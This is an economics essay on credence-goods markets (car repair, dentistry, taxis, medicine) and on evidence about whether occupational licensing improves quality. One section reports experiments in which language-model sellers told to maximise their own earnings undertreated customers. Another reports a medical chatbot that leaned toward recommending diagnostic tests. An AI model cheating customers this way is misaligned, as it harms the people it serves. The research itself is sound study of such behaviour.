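A customer told that she needs only the minor treatment can accept it for 2. Half the time it will fail and she will return and pay 5 more, so she expects to spend 4.50 in all. If she walks out, she pays 1 to find another expert. He will charge her 5 unless her problem is minor and he is honest, so she expects to spend 5.25 in all. She therefore accepts, even though she knows the odds. She also accepts a major recommendation, since 5 is less than 5.25. The dishonest expert sells an unnecessary major treatment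 to customers with minor problems and two treatments to customers with major ones.

A seller can profit from selling a cheap treatment that fails, because the customer comes back for a second one when finding someone new costs more. The seller would gain much less if the first payment had to be credited against the second. But Xu and colleagues find that undertreatment can persist even then, because customers who distrust expensive recommendations are more likely to accept the cheap one. Undertreatment disappears if customers resent the failed treatment enough to avoid the seller responsible, provided that sellers can see a customer's treatment history.

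### Separating diagnosis from treatment

A more direct remedy is to forbid the person who diagnoses the problem from selling the cure. Emons calls this perhaps the simplest mechanism and gives the example of doctors, who prescribe drugs, and pharmacists, who sell them. A doctor who doesn't sell drugs has no financial reason to overprescribe them unless a pharmacist pays him to.

Separating diagnosis from repair is expensive when, as with a gearbox, finding the fault takes much of the same work as fixing it. In the worked example, a seller who always overtreats wastes 4 on half his customers, an average of 2 per customer. If separate diagnosis adds more than 2 to the cost of each visit, customers as a group are better off accepting the overtreatment.

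Paid referrals can bring the conflict of interest back. If a garage pays an independent inspector for every car he sends, the inspector again earns more by finding faults. But referrals also have a legitimate use. *Information Acquisition, Referral, and Organization* (Grassi and Ma, 2016) models two experts, either of whom may be able to serve a particular client at a lower cost. An expert who investigates can pass the client to the other for a fee.

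Diagnosis also takes effort, which the customer usually can't observe. The equal margins that discourage lying don't reward this effort. At prices of 6 and 10, with no liability, a mechanic earns 4 whether he examines the car or guesses, and guessing is easier. Liability with a single price of 8 can give him a reason to examine it. If he skips the diagnosis, he must fit a new motor every time to be sure of fixing the car, at a cost of 6. If he examines the car, the repair costs him 4 on average, so he will do so as long as the diagnosis costs him less than 2. Separating diagnosis from repair removes this incentive, because the inspector no longer pays for the repairs.

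Competition may not lead experts to put enough effort into diagnosis. In *Second Opinions and Price Competition*, Pesendorfer and Wolinsky (2003) studied experts who compete by offering contracts to customers who can get several opinions. They found a tension between price competition and effort, and the market did worse than it could have even with the same hidden information. Selling advice separately is difficult partly because a customer can take a careful expert's diagnosis to a discounter who spends nothing on diagnosis.

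### What a competence test leaves out

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, every expert diagnoses perfectly, and each treatment cures the problem it is meant for. All the cheating therefore comes from competent sellers, who would pass a licensing examination and still have the same incentive to overtreat. A taxi driver who has to learn every street in the city, for example, can still take a passenger on a needlessly long route. In practice some sellers are incompetent, and a test that excludes them will prevent some honest mistakes, but it doesn't change what the remaining sellers earn from a needless repair.

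Greater skill can make deliberate cheating more common. In the model of Xu and colleagues, more accurate diagnosis leads dishonest experts to mistreat customers more often if nearly all the other experts are honest. Customers trust recommendations more when mistakes are rare, which makes a false recommendation easier to sell. When most experts are dishonest, more accurate diagnosis leads dishonest experts to mistreat customers less often.

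Required training can also make the margins unequal. Suppose a course reduces the cost of a major repair from 6 to 5 while the prices stay at 6 and 10. The major repair now earns 5 and the minor one 4, so a mechanic who was content to be honest has a reason to fit a new motor in every car. Customers who knew about the change could restore equal margins by insisting on a price of 9 for the major repair. If an insurer or a public fee schedule sets the prices, they may stay wrong for years. In Shapiro's model, reducing the cost of careful work always makes honesty easier to sustain, but the customer in that model already knows which service she needs.

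Licensing boards often ask for good character as well as skill. Keeping out people with a record of fraud protects the customers they would have cheated, but it may not improve the behaviour of those who get through. *Credence Goods Markets With Conscientious And Selfish Experts* (2011) shows that the presence of conscientious experts can make selfish ones cheat more, under both monopoly and competition. Xu and colleagues find that when most problems are serious, a rise in the share of honest experts from a low level can leave customers worse off, because they become more willing to accept a cheap treatment that won't work.

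Licensing can also limit the number of experts. Emons suggests that a regulator could try to use it to admit just enough experts to serve the market, so that none are idle. In his model, those experts then keep the whole gain from trade. Limiting their number also gives sellers the market power that makes it profitable to mistreat some groups of customers.

Rules about conduct deal with the incentive more directly. A licensing law could require garages to itemise bills, return old parts, redo failed repairs free, or leave diagnosis to someone else. The state could impose the same rules on a trade that anyone may enter. A licence adds the threat of expulsion, which works only if the board learns about the offence. Customers seldom know when they have been overtreated, so a board that relies on complaints will hear mostly about undertreatment. This gives a mechanic who fears losing his licence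 one more reason to fit the new motor.

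## How often experts cheat, and what stops them

Complaints miss most overtreatment, so researchers measuring cheating have to know what the customer needs before she meets the seller. Some run laboratory markets where they decide what each customer's problem is, and others send out undercover customers whose condition they already know.

### A laboratory market

In their 2011 experiment, Dulleck and colleagues tested the predictions about liability and verifiability on 936 students. Each group had four sellers and four customers, who played 16 rounds for real money. The payoffs were the same as in the worked example, with repairs that cost the seller 2 and 6.

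The experimenters switched liability, verifiability, reputation and competition on and off in all 16 possible combinations. With reputation, customers could recognise a seller they had dealt with before. With competition, they could choose among four sellers instead of meeting one at random.

The software enforced both safeguards perfectly. These are the results without reputation or competition:

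| Safeguard | Customers who traded | Efficiency | Undertreatment | Customer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 18% | 53% | 1.00 |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% | 1.06 |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | Impossible | 2.12 |
| Both | 82% | 81% | Impossible | 2.37 |

Efficiency is the share of the possible gain from trade that the market achieved. The undertreatment rate covers customers who had a major fault and bought a repair.

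Liability worked about as well as theory predicted, but verifiability made almost no difference. With neither safeguard, almost half the customers traded, although theory predicted that none would. On average they would have earned more by staying out, but they learned this slowly. Among customers not protected by liability, 57 percent traded again in the round after a successful repair, compared with 32 percent after undertreatment.

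With no safeguards, 27 percent of sellers did the right repair in all 16 rounds, even at their own expense, while a similar share always did the minor repair and charged for the major one. Where sellers could overcharge, they did so 88 percent of the time without liability and 75 percent with it. Overcharging cost customers little because the posted prices for the two repairs were usually close. Overtreatment was rare, at 6 percent or less in every baseline condition.

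### Why verifiability failed

Only about 4 percent of the price lists had the equal margins that the theory predicts under verifiability, and about 95 percent made the minor repair more profitable.

The most common prices were 6 for the minor repair and 8 for the major one. These prices look fair because an honest seller and his customer each gain 4 from a minor repair and 2 from a major one. But a seller who finds a major fault can still earn 4 by doing only the minor repair, and the customer pays 6 for a car that doesn't run.

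Sellers who posted equal margins on minor and major repairs still overtreated 40 percent of the customers with minor faults. Dulleck and colleagues explain this by some sellers' dislike of earning less than their customers. At prices of 4 and 8, for example, the seller earns 2 on either repair, while a customer with a minor fault gains 6 from a minor repair but only 2 from a major one. The seller can therefore eliminate this gap without earning any less by doing the major repair. In a companion study, Dulleck and colleagues found that only a minority of sellers cared only about their own earnings.

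Under liability alone, a needless major repair would cost the seller 4 without reducing the customer's gain.

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, repeated the market online, with about 300 people in each role and only one round under each rule. His sellers used equal margins more often, and only 15 to 20 percent of them overcharged. Verifiability still didn't help, since about two thirds of customers traded with or without it, compared with about 80 percent under liability. Verifiability's failure is therefore not limited to one group of students or one set of badly chosen prices.

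### Reputation and competition

Competition made markets busier in the 2011 experiment, but it was a poor substitute for liability. The table gives efficiency in all 16 conditions.

| Safeguard | No reputation or competition | Reputation | Competition | Reputation and competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| Liability | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
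| Both | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

With no safeguards, reputation raised trade from 45 to 63 percent and reduced overcharging from 88 to 62 percent. Undertreatment, which does customers far more harm, stayed at 56 percent. Sellers earned more because customers trusted them more, but customers were no better off. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that the chance to build a reputation may have made customers too trusting.

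This was a hard test for reputation. Customers knew only how a seller had treated them, and in any round half of them had a minor fault, which the cheap repair fixed even if the seller would also have used it on a major one. In two similar experiments, Huck, Lünser and Tyran found that reputation had large effects when buyers always discovered bad quality, and that telling buyers about other people's experiences added little to the effect of their own. The difference in results is therefore more likely to come from how often customers detect cheating, which also determines the premium in Shapiro's model.

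Competition cut prices by about 2 and raised trade to 73 percent without safeguards and to 99 percent with liability alone, but it did not reduce undertreatment. Under liability, sellers undercut one another so much that they earned 1.23 on average, less than the 1.6 they would have got by not trading. Combining verifiability, reputation and competition reduced undertreatment to 36 percent, but the market achieved only about half of what liability alone achieved.

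Outside the laboratory, liability is often hard to prove, and verifiability can fail too. Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017), in *The Economics of Credence Goods – a Survey of Recent Lab and Field Experiments*, point out that a garage could show the customer an old part from someone else's car as proof of a repair.

### When the diagnosis may be wrong

Sellers in the 2011 experiment also knew exactly what each customer needed. Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues (2023) dropped that assumption in *Diagnostic uncertainty and insurance coverage in credence goods markets. An experiment*, a laboratory study with 576 participants. Sellers received a diagnosis that was always right in some markets and right 70 percent of the time in others. In still other markets, they chose how much to spend on accuracy. A seller who gave the cheap service to a customer with a major problem had to pay the customer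 50 in compensation.

The numbers in the experiment show how uncertainty can turn such a penalty into a reason to overtreat. Major problems had a probability of 40 percent. If a 70 percent accurate test indicates a minor problem, the chance that the problem is really major is

(0.4 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7) ≈ 22 percent.

The cheap service therefore carries an expected penalty of about 11. If both services earn the same margin, a seller who cares only about money will sell everyone the expensive one, which always works. He will follow the test only if the cheap service earns at least 11 more than the expensive one.

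Balafoutas and colleagues found that less accurate diagnosis led to fewer efficient treatments and made customers less willing to trade. Insurance made sellers less likely to provide the efficient treatment and reduced what they spent on diagnosis. Insurance still improved the market overall, because insured customers traded more often.

This helps explain why needless treatment is a bigger worry in medicine than it was in the 2011 experiment. Doctors' diagnoses are uncertain, and their patients can sue. Insurers or public bodies often set the fees, and patients seldom pay the whole bill.

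### Undercover customers

*Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reviews field experiments in which sellers didn't know researchers were watching. In one, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020) sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Switzerland. Fifty of them, or 27.8 percent, recommended treatment.

Because every dentist saw the same patient, differences between patients' teeth can't explain why the dentists disagreed. Some of the 50 may have made an honest mistake, and the rate might have been different with another patient. But dentists recommended needless treatment significantly more often when the patient appeared to have a low socio-economic status. Honest mistakes wouldn't normally depend on a patient's apparent status, though dentists may have expected poorer patients to take less care of their teeth.

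Cheating looks more common in car repair. The US Department of Transportation once estimated that about half of all American car repairs were unnecessary. Henry Schneider (2012) took a car to garages undercover and found that more than half of the repairs were unnecessary. In an earlier version of the study, he reported all three kinds of cheating: needless work, neglect of urgent defects, and bills for parts and labour that the garage hadn't provided.

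An unnecessary repair can also result from a wrong diagnosis, and researchers can't distinguish that from fraud on the basis of a single visit. In a laboratory experiment by Beck and colleagues (2014), professional mechanics playing sellers were significantly more likely than other participants to supply unnecessary services. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer suggest that the mechanics may have been applying rules of thumb from their training. If so, training can itself encourage overtreatment, for example by teaching mechanics to replace a part whenever in doubt.

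The best evidence that sellers exploit ignorance comes from taxis in Athens. Balafoutas, Beck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2013) had three passengers take the same route at almost the same time, each in a different taxi. The first gave only the destination, in Greek. The second also spoke Greek but added that he didn't know the city. The third said the same as the second, but in English. The passengers made 348 trips with satellite trackers, so the researchers could compare the routes and calculate the correct fares.

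About 45 percent of drivers took at least a short detour. Drivers took longer detours with foreigners and with Greeks from another city than with apparent locals, and the detours for the two groups of newcomers did not differ significantly. But drivers overcharged 23 percent of foreigners and only 6 percent of Greek speakers. Fares are the same throughout Greece, so a Greek from another city would know the tariff but not the streets. Drivers therefore seem to have cheated passengers mainly where they thought the passengers lacked knowledge.

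Comparing passengers in this way deals with a weakness in the 45 percent figure. The researchers measured detours against the shortest of the three trips, so a driver who avoided a traffic jam might appear to have taken a detour. But traffic can't explain why drivers took newcomers further than locals. The gap in overcharging is harder to interpret, because some drivers may have been more willing to cheat foreigners.

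The amounts were small. Detours added less than €1 to the average fare, and overcharging, when it happened, added about €3, or 25 percent. Even among foreigners, 77 percent paid the correct fare for the route, although their drivers would probably never see them again. A meter and an official tariff are meant to make a taxi trip verifiable, but they give less protection to a passenger who doesn't know the tariff.

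Sellers also charge more when someone else is paying. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016) took computers to repair shops in Austria and told some of the shops that an insurer would cover the bill. According to Balafoutas and colleagues, the shops charged insured owners about 80 percent more. Most of the fraud was billing for too many hours, but some shops also replaced parts unnecessarily. Incompetence is an unlikely explanation, because insurance doesn't affect what is wrong with a computer. The experiment measures the effect of insurance better than it shows how often shops cheat ordinary customers.

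A later field experiment by the same three researchers tested two possible remedies for cheating in computer repairs. Erlei reports that online ratings improved customers' outcomes, but giving customers the means to diagnose the fault themselves did not. This result gives more support to reputation as a remedy than the 2011 experiment did, perhaps because ratings combine many customers' experiences.

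### Were the cheats licensed?

Dentists in Switzerland and taxi drivers in Greece need a licence, so some licensed sellers do recommend needless treatment or overcharge. American car mechanics generally don't need one, but the lower figure for dentists doesn't show that licensing reduces cheating. The dental figure is a share of visits by a healthy patient, while Schneider's figure for mechanics is a share of repairs. The two trades also differ in training, prices and customers. None of these experiments compared licensed and unlicensed sellers of the same service.

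Other studies show that licensed professionals respond to what they are paid. Japanese doctors who both prescribe and sell drugs tend to choose those with higher margins, even after allowing for the patient's condition. In the United States, doctors who bought their own MRI scanners and could bill for the scans ordered many more. In India, life insurance agents working on commission recommended a suitable product to undercover customers in as few as 5 percent of cases. These findings fit the argument that testing sellers' competence does not change their incentives.

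### Language models as sellers

Erlei also tested language models, the software behind AI chatbots, in the credence-goods market. He used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. In markets where models played both sellers and customers, none of the customers ever bought a repair when sellers were not liable, but all of them did when sellers were liable.

Erlei then had people buy from the model, which he had instructed to maximise the seller's earnings. With no safeguards, 44 to 50 percent of customers traded, compared with 66 percent when the sellers were human. The market's total income was about 38 percent of the maximum, against 61 percent with human sellers. Under liability, income was about 84 percent of the maximum in both kinds of market.

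Equal margins may do little to guarantee that customers get the right repair. After Erlei gave the model data from the human markets, it set prices of 4 and 8 under verifiability and attracted as many customers as human sellers did. It then did the minor repair every time, although the major one would have earned just as much.

Erlei also let human sellers hand their decisions to the model. Most did, and more did when they could choose its objective. When customers could see the chosen objective, 11 percent of sellers picked a model that maximised the seller's earnings, compared with 53 percent when the objective was hidden. The market's income without safeguards rose from 52 to 74 percent of the maximum. The experimenter guaranteed that the disclosures were true. Erlei acknowledges that without such a guarantee every seller would have a reason to claim good intentions, and customers would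 learn nothing from the claims.

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, ran a similar study with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 playing every role. In single-round markets without safeguards, customers bought only when sellers were instructed to maximise the combined earnings of both sides. Over 16 rounds, prices fell and most customers came back, but sellers not told to consider the customer kept undertreating. Letting customers recognise sellers raised total income in some markets and lowered it in others.

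Erlei and Meub compared these repeated markets with the human ones from 2011. The figures below are for markets with competition but no reputation.

| Sellers | Undertreatment, no safeguard | Efficiency, no safeguard | Undertreatment, verifiability | Efficiency, verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 13% | 53% | 34% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated objective | 100% | 47% | 100% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1, own earnings | 100% | 50% | 97% | 20% |
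| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 89% | 0% | 75% |
| GPT-5.1, combined earnings | 6% | 87% | 3% | 95% |

The simulated sellers are poor stand-ins for people. Verifiability raised efficiency in the human markets but reduced it when GPT-5.1 had no stated objective, so a regulator who tested the rule on models could misjudge its effect on garages. Models also sent most of their business to one cheap seller, while people spread theirs more widely. The comparison isn't exact, because human sellers who attracted no customers earned 1.6, while model sellers in the same position earned nothing.

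The studies are more informative about AI systems that act as sellers, though the evidence is still limited. A one-sentence change in the instructions cut undertreatment from almost every case to almost none, so the rates depend heavily on what the operator asks for. Even with no stated objective, the models weren't neutral, because they were still told to play a participant and find a strategy for a game between "Player A" and "Player B", with no mention of patients or repairs. A medical chatbot works under different instructions and usually doesn't set prices or carry out the treatment. Newer models have since replaced both of those tested.

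### A chatbot before the appointment

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, tested AI advice in a field experiment at a public hospital in Sichuan, China. For a month in 2025, they gave a random half of the patients who booked online with certain doctors access to a medical chatbot before their visit. The doctors and the hospital still provided the treatment. The main comparison covers 11,666 visits, and patients used the chatbot before 17 percent of the visits for which they had access.

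When the chatbot mentioned antibiotics, it added a warning 88 percent of the time, but when it mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without any warning 94.5 percent of the time. Most patients hadn't asked about medicines or tests.

Treatment changed in the same direction. Access to the chatbot reduced the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87 percent, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from about 23 percent. Few patients used the chatbot, so the estimated effects on those who did are much larger, with a fall of 27 points for prescriptions and a rise of 16 points for tests. Total spending didn't change significantly.

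The changes occurred mostly among doctors who said they welcomed what patients had learned elsewhere. Doctors didn't treat their other patients differently, and their prescribing returned to normal when the experiment ended. Patients with access to the chatbot said they were less inclined to follow the doctor's advice, though only 13 percent of patients answered the survey.

Chen and colleagues attribute the tilt to developers' fear of legal liability. A developer might be blamed for recommending a harmful drug, but the patient or the health system pays for a needless test. If they are right, the chatbot's advice is biased even though it earns nothing from the tests. Uncertain sellers in the laboratory similarly overtreated to avoid a penalty.

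Six other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also favored tests over medicines when given the patients' opening messages. They recommended tests without a warning in 92 to 99 percent of mentions, compared with 10 to 56 percent for medicines. Chen and colleagues argue that medical evidence alone can't explain such a wide range, so developers' design choices must matter. That is persuasive, but it doesn't establish that liability was the motive. A cautious doctor who could only exchange messages with a patient might also suggest a test before a drug.

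It is also unclear whether patients were better off, because the hospital's records list the drugs and tests they received but not which ones they needed. Chinese doctors are known to overprescribe antibiotics, so some of the missing prescriptions were probably unnecessary, but others may have been useful. Patients with access were slightly less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, but this result is statistically weak and could mean that they recovered, went elsewhere or gave up.

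## What licensing has done where it was measured

The undercover experiments on dentists and taxi drivers had no unlicensed sellers for comparison. To find out what a licence changes, economists have looked for occupations whose licensing laws differed between places or changed over time.

Simply comparing licensed with unlicensed workers would be misleading. In American surveys from 2015 to 2018, licensed workers earned about 30 percent more than unlicensed ones, but they were also older and better educated. The occupations differ too, since surgery is more dangerous than hairdressing whatever the law requires. Researchers therefore compare one occupation across states, or before and after a state changed its rules. Most of the evidence is American because each state sets its own rules, but licensing is common elsewhere. Hartley reports in *How occupational licensing hurts the poor and holds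 back growth* that, in surveys from many countries, a fifth to a quarter of workers had jobs that require a government licence.

However, states don't choose their rules at random. A state concerned about public health may license doctors and clean up its water in the same decade, and deaths would then fall even if licensing had no effect.

Quality is also hard to measure. Researchers have used complaints, customer ratings, malpractice cases and insurance rates. Pagliero points out in *Occupational licensing in the EU* that complaints depend on whether customers know how to complain and expect it to make a difference.

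### Occupations that only some states license

In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2022) infer the value of quality from what customers are willing to pay rather than measuring quality directly.

Dental assistants need a licence in Minnesota but not in Wisconsin, and electricians need one in Arizona but not in New Mexico. Kleiner and Soltas used a survey of about 625,000 workers to calculate what share of workers in each occupation and state held a licence. They looked at occupations where that share was unusually high for a state, compared with both the same occupation in other states and other occupations in the same state. They left out occupations that every state licenses.

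Moving an occupation from entirely unlicensed to entirely licensed raised hourly wages by 15 percent and weekly hours by 3 percent, and reduced employment by 29 percent. It also delayed young people's entry into the occupation by about 1.1 years. Most other studies also find that licensing raises wages, though *Occupational licensing has no effect on wages, but does increase access* (Work in Progress, 2017) reports no effect.

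As in Shapiro's model, a licence requires training that customers can't observe. Changes in the occupation's employment and total pay show who gains from the licence. If higher wages more than made up for the training, more people would enter the occupation, so a fall in employment means workers are worse off. If customers valued the improvement in quality more than the price rise, they would spend more on the occupation in total, so a fall in its total pay means customers are worse off.

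The effect on the occupation's surplus, meaning everything that workers and customers would lose if the state banned the occupation, is approximately

(change in employment)/σ + 1.2 × (change in total pay)/(ε − 1).

Here σ measures how readily people change occupation for better pay, and ε is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent. Kleiner and Soltas took both from earlier research and set them at 3 in their main estimate. The version of the data used in the model implies that employment falls by about 24 percent, so workers lose 8 percent of the surplus. Total pay falls by about 6 percent, so consumers lose another 3.5 percent. The total loss is about 12 percent, of which workers bear 70 percent and consumers 30 percent.

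Workers lose because the training costs them about 11 percent of their lifetime income, and higher wages make up only about 60 percent of that cost. If the law exempts established practitioners from the training, they get the higher wage without the cost, which helps explain why they support licensing.

Licensing raises the price of a $100 job to about $115. Kleiner and Soltas estimate that customers' higher willingness to pay offsets 80 percent of the increase, or $12, which leaves them $3 worse off. This loss is not statistically significant, so the data are also consistent with a small gain.

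The 80 percent figure depends heavily on ε. If ε is 3 and licensed work is no better, a 15 percent price rise should cut purchases by about 45 percent. Hours sold fell by only about a quarter, so customers must have thought the work had improved. But if ε is 1.5, the price rise alone would cut purchases by about 23 percent, nearly the whole fall.

| Assumed ε | Share of price rise offset | Consumers' loss | Total loss | Workers' share of loss |
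|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 23% | 14.1% | 22.2% | 37% |
| 3 | 81% | 3.5% | 11.6% | 70% |
| 6 | 92% | 1.4% | 9.5% | 85% |

Licensing reduces the surplus in every row, but the loss to workers depends on the fall in employment, which is less certain than it looks. When Kleiner and Soltas compared only similar occupations within the same state, the estimated fall shrank to about 8 percent and was no longer statistically significant. They also admit that they don't fully understand why only some states license a given occupation.

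A deeper difficulty is that willingness to pay measures what customers believe about quality. A driver who can't judge a repair may pay more for a licensed mechanic because she trusts the licence, whether or not his work is better. She may also pay too little for training whose value she doesn't recognise. Kleiner and Soltas mention the second possibility, with the example of homeowners who hire a handyman for a job that needs an electrician, but they leave out harm to third parties, such as passers-by at a building site. For credence goods, their method needs to be checked against direct evidence on quality.

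### Why common licences look better

Kleiner and Soltas also found that customers valued licensing more in occupations that more states license. Extending the trend in both directions, they estimate that a licence adds nothing to willingness to pay in an occupation that no state licenses, and about 50 percent in one that every state licenses, which would be enough to make licensing beneficial overall.

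The most likely reason is that states tend to license the occupations in which incompetence does more harm. For example, opticians who only dispense prescription glasses need a licence in 21 states, while ophthalmologists, who treat eye disease, need one in every state. Kleiner and Soltas conclude that deregulation should start with the occupations that few states license.

The estimate for doctors and lawyers is an extrapolation, because no state leaves them unlicensed. Occupations with equally common licences also vary widely around the trend. Kleiner and Soltas (2019) warned in an earlier version of the paper that their method is not powerful enough to judge any single occupation.

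*The Welfare and Labor Market Effects of Occupational Licensing* (Patiño Peña, 2021) is less favourable to deregulation, even for occupations that mostly employ people without a college education. Its model includes a lemons problem like Leland's, but the state sets a training requirement and a fee instead of a quality standard. Loosening the requirements enough to raise the licensed share of workers by one percentage point reduces consumer welfare by 1.1 percent. Abolishing the training requirement reduces it by 3.9 percent, while abolishing licence fees raises it by 0.1 percent.

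Patiño Peña fitted the model to data on wages and skills, and assumed that customers can't observe quality and that training improves it. The results therefore show what licensing is worth if these occupations have a lemons problem, but they are not evidence that the problem exists.

### Midwives and maternal deaths

The best direct evidence that licensing can improve quality comes from American midwives. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) studied 1900 to 1940, when 22 states required midwives to have a licence. Midwifery was unregulated before these laws. At the start of the period, most women gave birth at home with one attendant, either a doctor or a midwife, so researchers can link the outcome to one kind of provider.

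Licensing midwives reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8 percent. Deaths averaged 648 per 100,000 births over the period, so the reduction was nearly 50 per 100,000. Midwives attended about 40 percent of births before the First World War. If all the lives saved were among their patients, the death rate in that group fell by about 18 percent.

Anderson and colleagues tested several other explanations. If the states that passed these laws had become better at preventing infection in general, deaths from tetanus and from blood poisoning unrelated to childbirth should have fallen too, but they did not. Attendants sometimes hid maternal deaths by recording another cause, such as kidney disease, but deaths from those causes did not rise. Data from 539 towns and cities, some of which licensed midwives before their state did, showed a similar reduction of 6.7 percent after allowing for each place's existing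 trend.

The requirements were often modest. Mississippi set no examination and judged applicants on their character, cleanliness, intelligence and reputation for calling a doctor in difficult cases. California required applicants to graduate from a midwifery school and pass an examination. Licensing appears to have had a larger effect in states that required midwifery school, but much of what midwives learned was simple. An official in South Carolina described the instruction there as mainly "what not to do" and basic rules of cleanliness. Infection after childbirth caused about half of maternal deaths at the start of the century, so keeping hands clean could save many lives at little cost.

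Licensing doesn't seem to have caused a shortage of trained midwives. The number of women who listed midwifery as their occupation in the census rose slightly, though not significantly. The census mostly missed the relatives and neighbours who attended a birth or two a year, so nobody knows how many of them stopped helping or who replaced them.

Doctors campaigned for the midwife licensing laws, and some wanted to abolish midwifery altogether. They blamed midwives for infections, although studies at the time found that more mothers died when a doctor attended than when a trained midwife did. Doctors came to births from patients with contagious diseases and often used forceps unnecessarily. Most states already licensed doctors. The midwife laws benefited patients even though a competing profession had promoted them, partly on false grounds, so knowing who lobbied for a licence is a poor guide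 to its effects.

Licensing midwives has had a different effect more recently. Kiser studied births from 1989 to 2021 and found that home births rose by 20 to 30 percent when states began to license midwives who weren't nurses. There was little evidence that the health of mothers or infants changed. These licences widened the choice of provider, whereas the early laws were meant to keep untrained people out.

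### Doctors before 1930

Law and Kim (2004), in *Specialization and Regulation*, asked whether American licensing laws between 1880 and 1930 arose to protect buyers or to limit competition. Licensing reduced entry in only four of the eleven occupations they studied: medicine, dentistry, veterinary work and architecture. States with larger urban populations were more likely to pass licensing laws. Law and Kim think this is because people in cities bought from strangers and could rely less on local reputation. But occupations with more members in a state were also generally more likely to be licensed there, as we would expect if the laws were meant to limit competition.

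Researchers counted how many of seven medical licensing requirements each state imposed. Two requirements, a four-year medical degree and two years of college beforehand, most clearly reduced the number of doctors. They were also among the most likely to improve doctors' skills. States with stricter rules had fewer infant deaths, maternal deaths and deaths from appendicitis, but not fewer deaths overall or from cancer, which even the best doctors could not then treat.

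This is roughly the pattern to expect if licensing made doctors more competent. Diabetes doesn't fit it, because insulin became available in 1922 but stricter states had no fewer diabetes deaths. The evidence is also weaker than for midwives. Anderson and colleagues point out that the result for maternal deaths uses only two years of data, 1920 and 1930, so something else that changed in the stricter states could explain it.

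Law and Kim also re-examined the income data that Friedman and Kuznets had used, and found that doctors did not earn more in states with stricter rules. This is weak evidence against the monopoly explanation, because the data cover only 1929 to 1932, and a new entry rule can hardly change the total number of doctors in four years.

### Stricter rules for dentists, nurses and teachers

Most modern studies compare strict rules with looser ones, because few health or teaching jobs are now unregulated. Their results are less favourable to licensing. Kleiner and Kudrle (2000), as summarised by Anderson and colleagues, examined the teeth of US Air Force recruits. Recruits from states with the strictest rules for dentists had no better teeth than the others, although basic dental work seemed to cost more in those states.

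Rules about what nurses may do have had similar results. Infant mortality was no lower in states that barred nurse practitioners from prescribing controlled drugs. According to Pagliero, stricter rules for nurses raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3 to 16 percent.

The effects of teacher licensing depend on what is measured. According to Pagliero, Angrist and Guryan found that compulsory tests raised teachers' pay without attracting people with better educational backgrounds. Larsen (2013) found that stricter licensing may keep some high-quality teachers out and that it made students' results more unequal. *Appendix C*, the Institute for Justice's list of earlier research, includes one study with a negative result for college-entrance scores and another with a positive result for test scores in New York City.

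These findings are consistent with the evidence on midwives, because a state's first requirement may exclude people who don't know to wash their hands, while a further year of dental training excludes people who were probably already competent. Further requirements can keep raising the price after most of the benefit has been achieved.

### When customers can leave a review

Farronato and colleagues (2020) studied a website where people hire workers for home repairs and improvements. Customers gave much more weight to reviews and prices than to whether a worker had a licence. Stricter state licensing rules were associated with higher prices but not with more satisfied customers.

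The Institute for Justice (2022), which campaigns against licensing, compared ratings on the review site Yelp in neighbouring states with different rules. Seven of its nine comparisons showed no significant difference in quality, and the other two favoured the state with the lighter rules.

Hall, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers*, had a better measure of quality because they could observe how people drove as well as how passengers rated them. Uber generally sends the nearest driver, so whether a passenger gets a licensed one is largely chance. Hall and colleagues compared drivers around the border between New York City and New Jersey, and in Houston before and after deregulation, and found no consistent evidence that licensing improved the service. Drivers who joined in Houston after deregulation differed markedly from the licensed ones in age and experience,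 but they drove as well and got the same ratings.

Miron (2026) argues in *Freeing Workers to Work* that existing evidence does not support the claim that licensing keeps out poor providers. That reasonably summarises the research on platforms, but it is wrong about midwives. Miron also gives ratings too much weight where customers can't judge the work. A homeowner can see whether an electrician was punctual and whether the lights come on, but not whether the wiring behind the wall will start a fire in ten years. Ratings still help customers avoid bad sellers, so a licence may add little on a platform and more where nobody collects reviews.

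### After the licence is granted

A licence is evidence of later conduct only if someone checks that conduct and can punish bad work. Pagliero notes that licensing examinations test competence rather than performance on the job, and that there is little evidence on how closely the two are related. The threat of discipline may discourage bad work, but its effect is hard to measure, because a rise in punishments could mean either that the profession has become worse or that the board has become more vigilant.

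Senior members of an occupation often sit on its licensing board. They have the expertise to judge bad work but also an interest in keeping competitors out. In North Carolina, dentists controlled the dental board. When shopping malls and salons began to offer teeth whitening, the board sent the sellers letters threatening criminal liability for practising dentistry without a licence. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that boards controlled by members of the trade are not immune from competition law unless the state actively supervises them.

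One case can't show how boards usually divide their time between policing members and policing outsiders, and Pagliero says systematic evidence on how these bodies work is largely missing. The existing evidence concerns entry more than discipline. For example, Pagliero found that bar exams become harder when more candidates apply, which is difficult to justify if the exams are meant only to test whether a candidate is fit to practise.

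The evidence on midwifery laws suggests that supervision matters. New York City could inspect midwives' homes and equipment at any time, and several states forbade licensed midwives to use forceps or give drugs. Maternal deaths fell most in urban areas, and historical accounts suggest that officials enforced the laws less strictly in the countryside. This evidence is indirect, since cities differed from the countryside in other ways. A state can also regulate conduct without requiring a licence. More than twenty years before it licensed midwives, North Carolina required them to wash their hands before touching a patient.

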